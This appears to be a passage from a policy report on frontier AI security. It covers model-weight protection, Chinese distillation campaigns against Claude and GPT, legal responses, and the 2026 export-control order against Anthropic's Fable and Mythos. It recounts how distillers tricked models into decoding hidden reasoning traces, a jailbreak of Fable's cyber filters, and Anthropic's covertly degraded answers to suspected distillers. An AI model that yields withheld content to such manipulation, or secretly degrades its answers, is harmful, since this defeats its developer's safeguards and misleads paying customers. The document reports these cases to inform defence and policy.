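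Vetting at hiring would probably have missed Ding, who joined Google three years before he began copying files. Limits on what any employee can copy, or a rule that staff must declare outside jobs, would have been more likely to stop or catch him. Both measures apply to everyone, wherever they were born, but they make daily work more irritating.

Serving a model to customers conflicts with isolating it. A company with millions of users has to run its model in many data centres, some owned by cloud companies, and each data centre needs a copy of the weights. If twenty sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing their copy in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99^20). A developer could keep its newest model on an isolated site for its own research and sell only older ones, but it would lose revenue, and outside defenders would lack the best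 tool for finding flaws.

A developer has to commission a highly secure data centre years before it knows whether it will have a model that needs one. Nevo proposes to start with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. In an emergency, a developer could move a model that proved more dangerous than expected to a pilot site. Full-scale facilities would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars, as much as developing dozens of frontier models. The pilots look like good value even to someone who doubts the rest of the plan, particularly since RAND thinks proven technology is enough to build them.

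### What the government offers

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mostly concerns getting AI into military and intelligence use faster, but it also gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These may include:

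- sharing intelligence about threats
- exercises in which government and company teams test the defences together
- help with vetting staff
- joint research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

Threat intelligence is probably the most useful item. An agency that watches foreign hackers may know which of them are interested in a company and how they work. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information sharing second in importance. But employees without clearances cannot see the classified details. Nevo wants the government to speed up clearances for key people in the industry, a step the memorandum does not mention. The NSA also sometimes keeps software flaws secret for its own operations, so it will not tell companies everything. The Next Web reports that the White House has promised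 intelligence to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A smaller developer with a good model could be left out, which would make it an easier target for thieves.

Government help with vetting would give companies information that employers lack, such as whether an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer. But an applicant rejected on secret evidence cannot respond to it. Joint exercises would show how well a company withstands the methods states use, but would also reveal its weaknesses to an intelligence agency. That may concern foreign customers, who already worry about American surveillance. Government files can also leak, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the details of models and threats collected under Executive Order 14409 could attract malicious actors.

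The memorandum also calls for a plan for government computing facilities with "high security requirements", but some of it depends on funding that Congress would have to provide.

Accepting help may also tie a company more closely to a demanding customer. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or materially alter an AI system that American forces depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies may grant exceptions. A developer that wants to refuse certain military uses might hesitate to let the same agencies vet its staff. The privacy group EPIC objects to the memorandum more broadly, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

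### What the government could fund or require

Voluntary help reaches only companies that want it, and companies have a reason to spend too little on security whenever outsiders would bear part of the loss from a theft. In a hypothetical case, a security measure would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 20 per cent to 10, and the theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. The measure would be worth up to $200 million a year to the company, but up to $1 billion to society as a whole. Competition widens this gap, since a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind them.

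Nevo therefore proposes a national programme to make SL5 possible within two or three years. Government research agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware and software with mathematical proofs of security, and other agencies would design staff screening. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed employee credentials. Companies would have to fix the weaknesses these agencies found. The government would own the full-scale data centres and run them with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories.

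The programme would cost tens of billions, and if open-weight models catch up within months, it would protect each model only briefly. It makes most sense if frontier models become much more dangerous, or if a laboratory gets so far ahead that a theft would change the balance between countries. Nevo's emphasis on keeping the option open suits the uncertainty about whether either will happen. State ownership would also give whichever government is in power physical control over the most capable models, and closed sites would make it harder for independent researchers to examine them.

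Congress could instead require a minimum level of security by law, but it would have to choose the level. Experts broadly agree about SL1 and SL2, so a law at that level would be easy to write, but it would require less than Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Requiring SL4 would protect far better against states, but it would turn RAND's disputed benchmarks into legal duties. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, and developers that publish their weights would need an exemption, because weights that anyone can download cannot be kept secret. SL3 looks like the most defensible starting point for closed frontier models. It covers criminals and insiders, whom any company can reasonably be expected to guard against, and its rule against reading weights directly applies to employees regardless of where they were born.

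## Copying a model by training on its answers

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, a competitor can buy the model's answers and train on them. *Distillation* means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. American companies and agencies object to Chinese competitors covertly distilling models whose terms of use forbid it, using false accounts to collect very large volumes of answers.

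### How distillation works

Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at repairing software. It first chooses the prompts, perhaps a hundred thousand bug reports with the code they concern. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible together with the *reasoning trace*, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Then it filters them. A computer can run each proposed repair and throw out those that fail, and for tasks without a right answer the laboratory can ask the teacher itself to give marks. Finally, the laboratory adjusts the student's weights to reduce

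*L* = −Σ log *p*(token | prompt, earlier tokens),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. Developers use the same formula in pre-training, so the laboratory needs no new methods for this step, only better text.

A company can distil its own model more easily than a customer can. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who named the method in 2015, trained the student model on all the probabilities that the teacher model calculates. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 95 per cent chance of being the next word and "Sydney" 3 per cent, the student learns from both numbers. A customer usually sees only the word "Canberra", so the customer's student model needs more examples to learn as much.

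Many of the small, cheap models that companies sell alongside their flagship models come from distillation. Since 2024 OpenAI has let customers train its smaller models on the answers of its larger ones. DeepSeek published six small models it had distilled from R1, and R1's licence explicitly allows others to distil it too. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that American laboratories also distil Chinese open-weight models.

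Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has the whole model. Someone who distills it gets only an approximation, and needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. Someone who reads a published paper learns a method but doesn't copy a model. Chinese and American laboratories have learned from each other's papers, so a resemblance between two models does not by itself show distillation.

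### What a student can learn

In an early test of this method, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on only 17,000 reasoning traces, or worked solutions, and its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from about 17 to 57 per cent. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones, so the model was apparently learning how to organise a long piece of reasoning rather than memorising facts.

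许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic tested student models on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs real software. Those trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, while those that saw only summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full traces therefore makes distillation less effective, but 71.8 per cent is still a good score.

Distillation does not reveal how the teacher's developer designed the network, collected the data or ran the training, so the student's owner still has to work out how to build the next model. Safeguards usually do not transfer either. A student could in principle learn to refuse dangerous requests by training on the teacher's refusals, but a distiller has every reason to filter those refusals out. Anthropic also reports that students can gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities from exchanges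 that contain little about either. The company has a stake in that finding, though it fits what Li and colleagues observed about general reasoning.

### What the companies disclosed

In a memo dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" that used its models to filter data and imitate human feedback as well as to write examples, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). OpenAI also reported activity from Russia. The memo was addressed to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, summarised it for the same committee in April. He quotes no totals from it. Google also cited a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini in February, according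 to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security.

Anthropic gave much fuller counts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three laboratories. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave far higher figures and named seven laboratories.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
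|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count; bought transcripts from resellers |

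Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy resellers, known in the trade as "transfer stations". A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, spreads its customers' requests across them, and replaces each account that Anthropic bans. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look normal for a single developer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and from request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

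Companies protect their models' reasoning traces by showing customers only a summary, but distillers looked for ways around this. Anthropic's API returned an encrypted reference to each trace so that Claude could resume its reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and persuaded Claude to turn them back into text. Another laboratory sent more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, to find out which would work. OpenAI found something similar in a campaign that began in early July, in which the operators manipulated the model into reproducing what it was meant to withhold. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that they broke no encryption and entered no database.

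Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In the relayed material, Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user it believes had links to the Chinese army.

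These counts do not measure how much anyone learned. Relayed customer requests may never have been used for training, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had. But if 17,000 good examples can transform a small model, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report could have mattered. The evidence comes from Anthropic, a competitor that has long supported export controls on China, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. However, Anthropic's claims are specific enough that the accused companies could contest them in detail.

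### The September 2026 advisory

The US government had already taken up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, circulated a memo about the "industrial-scale" campaigns on 23 April, about three weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing. The State Department then told diplomats to raise the subject with other governments, according to TechRadar.

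In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (named as Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens across millions of exchanges from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They describe the same transfer stations that Anthropic described, along with bulk purchases of premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. They go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

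If the agencies use "likely" as American intelligence analysts normally do, it means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Even a government that knows what its companies are doing may not have ordered or paid for it, so the advisory does not support Mahmood's description of a "state-backed campaign".

The agencies list models and skills, but publish no logs, documents or account records that would let readers check their claims. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to withhold such evidence. Anthropic's reports partly corroborate the agencies' account, since they accuse five of the same six companies, all but StepFun. But the two accounts are probably not independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

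The dates in the entry on DeepSeek also conflict. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At most three of the twelve existed by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", which isn't the exact name of any OpenAI model. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, both after the stated distillation period.

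Perhaps the agencies mean later versions. DeepSeek kept the names when it updated its models, releasing a new R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have helped to train the May version of R1, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could have helped to train V3.2. This reading would explain the list of models but not the dates. It would also weaken the accusation, because the agencies refer to the R1 of "early 2025", the model that made DeepSeek famous, and at least nine of the twelve listed models could not have helped to train that version.

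Moonshot's entry has smaller oddities. It lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, though the second is Google's nickname for the first. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI releases for free under a permissive licence, and GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would have been of little use for training newer models. The entry looks hastily compiled from somebody's raw records. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model was trained on which, though not to doubt that the campaigns took place.

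The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work, but that does not follow. To know how much distillation contributed to a model, somebody would have to train it again without the distilled data and compare the two versions, much as Moonshot did when it filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What China and the companies reply

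China's foreign ministry called the April memo slander. After Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July, the state newspaper China Daily published the Chinese response in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The commerce ministry's October denial was a response to the sanctions over Linwei Ding, not to the advisory.

DeepSeek gave the most detailed reply in September 2025, before the advisory, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It told the journal's referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It admitted that V3 was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose. This would explain why V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood treats as evidence of large-scale distillation. DeepSeek's reply does not address Anthropic's later claim to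 have traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers.

### How much Chinese progress distillation explains

Nobody outside the laboratories has measured the effect of distillation. Mahmood concedes that it is "hard to estimate", but argues that independent innovation could hardly explain why Chinese models have trailed American ones so steadily, by about seven months on average. Copying each new model as it appears would keep a developer a fixed distance behind, but so would reading the same papers, hiring from the same universities and getting good chips a little later. The seven-month average also goes back to 2023, whereas the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. If distillation were the main cause, the gap should have behaved differently before then.

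DeepSeek's R1 paper is the best public evidence, and it supports both sides. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. Its score on the mathematics competition that Li and colleagues used rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Other groups have since obtained similar gains with the method, so a Chinese laboratory could evidently achieve strong reasoning without copying it from another model.

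The same paper compares reinforcement learning with distillation from R1 on a smaller model of 32 billion weights. The model scored 47 per cent with reinforcement learning and 72.6 per cent with distillation. A laboratory that is short of chips therefore has much to gain from training on a stronger model's answers.

Other Chinese advances could not have come from a teacher's answers, because answers do not reveal how to build a model cheaply. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way to compress the data a model stores about earlier text, which cut the memory needed by 93 per cent compared with its previous model. Moonshot improved Muon, a training algorithm first published in the United States, used the new version to train Kimi K2, and published the improvement. Fedasiuk, who wants sanctions on the worst offenders, also credits Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents, and expects that stopping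 distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3. Distillation therefore replaces little of the pre-training that gives a model its breadth, but it can replace much of the expensive post-training that makes a model good at coding and long tasks, which is where recent gains have come from. At Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6, $25 per million output tokens, the 300 billion tokens would cost about $7.5 million. Chinese users of transfer stations pay 70 to 90 per cent less than official prices, according to Lawfare.

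The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee found in November that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on extraction. "Much" is defensible for coding and agent skills, but "core" is too strong for these companies' work as a whole. The coming year should provide a better test, because Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that it has cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI has tightened protections on its models too. If the agencies are right, Chinese models that start training after October 2026 should fall noticeably further behind. But BIS also tightened access to chips in November, so a slowdown would have at least two possible causes.

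### Whether it is illegal

Distilling Claude or GPT to build a competing model violates Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms of use. This is a breach of contract, so the company can close the account and sue for damages. But suing a lab in Beijing is slow, and a lab that bought transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. Copyright offers little help because American law generally does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author.

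Trade-secret law is more promising for the reasoning traces than for the answers. The federal statute protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring that information by improper means such as misrepresentation, but expressly allows reverse engineering. A company can hardly call its answers secret when it sells them to anyone, but it does hide the traces, and the distillers lied to get them. The volume of copying may matter even for public answers. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

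Computer-fraud law fits this kind of copying less well than the word "attack" suggests. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that someone authorized to access part of a computer system does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using the information there for a forbidden purpose. Ordinary fraud statutes do cover stolen API keys and payment cards.

Fedasiuk would therefore punish the fraud but not distillation itself, partly because a ban on distillation could not work when any legitimate customer can turn saved answers into training data. An American judge drew a comparable line in a 2025 case against Anthropic, ruling that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Drawing the line at how the material was obtained seems right for distillation too, and prosecutors would not have to prove how much a student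 model learned.

### Countermeasures and who pays for them

Anthropic now stops many developers from editing earlier parts of a conversation after Claude has reasoned about them, because distillers used such edits to extract its reasoning. The rule applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For several other models, it applies to accounts opened since 31 August. Honest developers also edit conversations to correct mistakes or save money, and some have to rewrite their software because of the rule.

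Anthropic also runs classifiers to detect extraction attempts. 许 reports that they wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, and that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. An honest firm that sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to a hundred of them blocked and still be charged for them. Anthropic has also lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It admits that the industry has a financial incentive not to block distillers, since they are paying customers.

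OpenAI has also made its models' reasoning harder to extract. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, attackers got protected reasoning out of GPT-6 Astra in 54 per cent of attempts and out of GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2 per cent. O’Shei, a software developer, objects that users pay for those reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an agent is going wrong. The complaint is fair, because a company that runs agents unattended may see the first sign of trouble in the reasoning. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) adds that OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week and removes whole networks at once. Students, academics and hobbyists in China use the same proxies as the laboratories, so many of them presumably lose access too.

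One of the agencies' three main recommendations is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Anthropic had already tried this with Claude Fable 5, secretly degrading its answers when it suspected distillation. Researchers objected that hidden changes could corrupt honest tests, and in June 2026 Anthropic apologised and promised to visibly hand such requests to an older model instead. Distillers who see a refusal know to try something else, but if the changes are hidden, no customer can be sure of getting the product they paid for.

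Defences at one company also push distillers towards other companies' models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable and moved to an older Claude model and to a rival American model whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. The reported fall of 90 to 99 per cent covers only extraction from Claude that Anthropic can detect.

### Bills and sanctions

By early December 2026 the United States had neither passed a law against distillation nor sanctioned a company for it. Zhipu was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence for American technology, but it had been added in January 2025 for other reasons. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no company had been added over distillation by mid-October. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation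 in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to add the laboratories to the list and Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill on the theft of AI models. On 20 November OpenAI asked for legislation and tighter export controls, and the House committees recommended that Washington "impose costs on illicit extraction".

Two other proposals would restrict the government's own use of Chinese AI. H.R. 10670, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose the same ban on the Defense Department and extend it to models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation. An American company that had lawfully distilled an open Chinese model could lose its defence contracts, but the bill would not penalise Chinese companies for distilling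 American models. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

The administration has some reason to wait. Trump has been negotiating with Beijing on trade, and Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, thinks the companies' own defences reduce the need for government action. Also, an Entity List designation would hurt a laboratory mainly by cutting off chips and other American technology, much of which export controls already restrict.

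## Government review of new models and export controls on access

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI were almost entirely about chips. On 2 June, President Trump set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using two models that Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The department withdrew its order on 30 June, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

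### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. An *export* sends or takes a controlled item out of the United States, whether by shipment or email. A *re-export* sends the item from one foreign country to another, as when a German firm sells an American chip to a Turkish one. An *in-country transfer* changes the item's user or use within the same foreign country.

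A *deemed export* happens when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its office, it has exported the code to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, wherever they were born.

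These rules fit a file of model weights fairly well. If the weights are controlled, a developer exports them by sending them to Toronto or by giving a copy to a Canadian employee in San Francisco. But a customer in Toronto who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration wrote an export rule for model weights in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule added a category to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also sorted countries into three tiers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under American arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and everyone else faced caps on imported computing power.

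The rule did not cover open-weight models. For other models, it controlled copies of the weights but not the outputs. A Brazilian bank, for example, could have kept using an American model through an API, but the developer would have needed a licence to give the bank a copy of the weights.

In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Woodward and Rogoyski say the rule was rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The administration did not replace it, so a year later the Commerce Department had no working rule for frontier models.

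### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 told agencies led by the NSA to develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyber operations. A model that passes a threshold becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The NSA is an understandable choice because it knows better than a civilian agency what real attackers can do. But a foreign developer might struggle to explain at home why it gave a model to an American intelligence service.

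A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still in development will qualify. If it will, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the release to partners.

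The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This limits what officials can do under that section but does not change their powers under other laws.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the review is also weak because the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for these criteria,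 because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published test, while a rural hospital would gain no improper advantage from knowing how to qualify as a partner.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a general-use model with filters against cyber misuse, and Mythos 5, a more specialised model for approved institutions.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an *is-informed letter* signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. This one required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide, including for Americans, whom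 the letter did not cover. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the restriction in a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover Fable 5, the model built for the public. The likely reason is that the government could vet the listed organisations, but officials no longer trusted the filters that Fable's safety depended on.

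On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company began restoring access the next day, with tighter safeguards on Fable.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly raised the alarm. One of its researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past Fable's filters, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out David Sacks's account of the government's case, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's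 *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later defended the letter before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the department. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role.

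Anthropic replied on the evening of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had seen a demonstration in which somebody asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that American and British government testers and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

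The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because a jailbreak can be real even if the person demonstrating it only asked for something trivial. The important question was whether the same trick would also have produced working attacks on well-defended software, and neither side has published evidence on that. An attacker could plausibly disguise a request by asking a model to "fix" code, since the espionage group of 2025 had also told Claude that it was doing defensive work, but defenders make the same request every day. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and that a researcher who had reviewed the findings called the order an "own goal".

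Anthropic objected to the lack of published criteria and to a letter that gave no details of the danger. It did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay days earlier, provided it came with outside assessment and protection against favouritism.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because the company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since the winter. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side contests.

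The Defense Department had used special versions of Claude since March 2025, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Late that year it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for AI's surveillance capabilities.

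On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

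Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the company had been entitled to a hearing first. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. The Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier. A narrower case about a different rule that the Pentagon had used for the same purpose was still before the federal appeals court in Washington at the end of August.

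When the June letter arrived, the government had already punished Anthropic illegally once, although no court had issued a final ruling. Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the Commerce Department to explain the threat publicly, since silence encouraged suspicion.

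Some evidence also points away from a vendetta. The warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's own investors, which had no obvious reason to harm it. The letter came from the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, and was withdrawn after 18 days. On 26 June another developer announced that it was also limiting a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lin's ruling dealt with the Pentagon's motives and did not examine the Commerce Department's. The public evidence fits a genuine security concern that officials handled badly at least as well as it fits a vendetta, but a company that receives a private order without reasons can't easily tell which it is facing.

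### Whether a model is "technology"

The letter cited section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence, and a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither ground can support the order unless export law controls models and counts using one as an export.

Model weights are the best candidate for "technology" in the legal sense, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But the letter applied to the models themselves, which Mayer Brown considers a first. Legally, technology also has to help develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name one.

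Fable's answers might be subject to export controls instead. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable wrote a working exploit, that text could be information needed for controlled hacking tools. This theory is reasonable for exploits, but it does not cover a contract summary or a soup recipe. The department could use it to block the whole model only by showing that the filters failed to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point on which the two sides disagreed. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not mention individual answers.

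The Harvard Law Review also suggests Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software. This argument looks weak because the public had wide access to Fable's answers but never to its weights or code.

### Whether remote use is a "release"

Even if a model is controlled technology, a customer who uses it has not necessarily received it. BIS addressed this for ordinary software in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's summary, remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing.

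A Fable customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the network's design or the source code. This counts as a service, not an export, under the existing interpretation.

The department's best reply would be that access might still reveal the technology slowly, through distillation. The Chinese campaigns show that this danger is real. In response, Harvard Law Review points to *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. A patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it, yet the EAR expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

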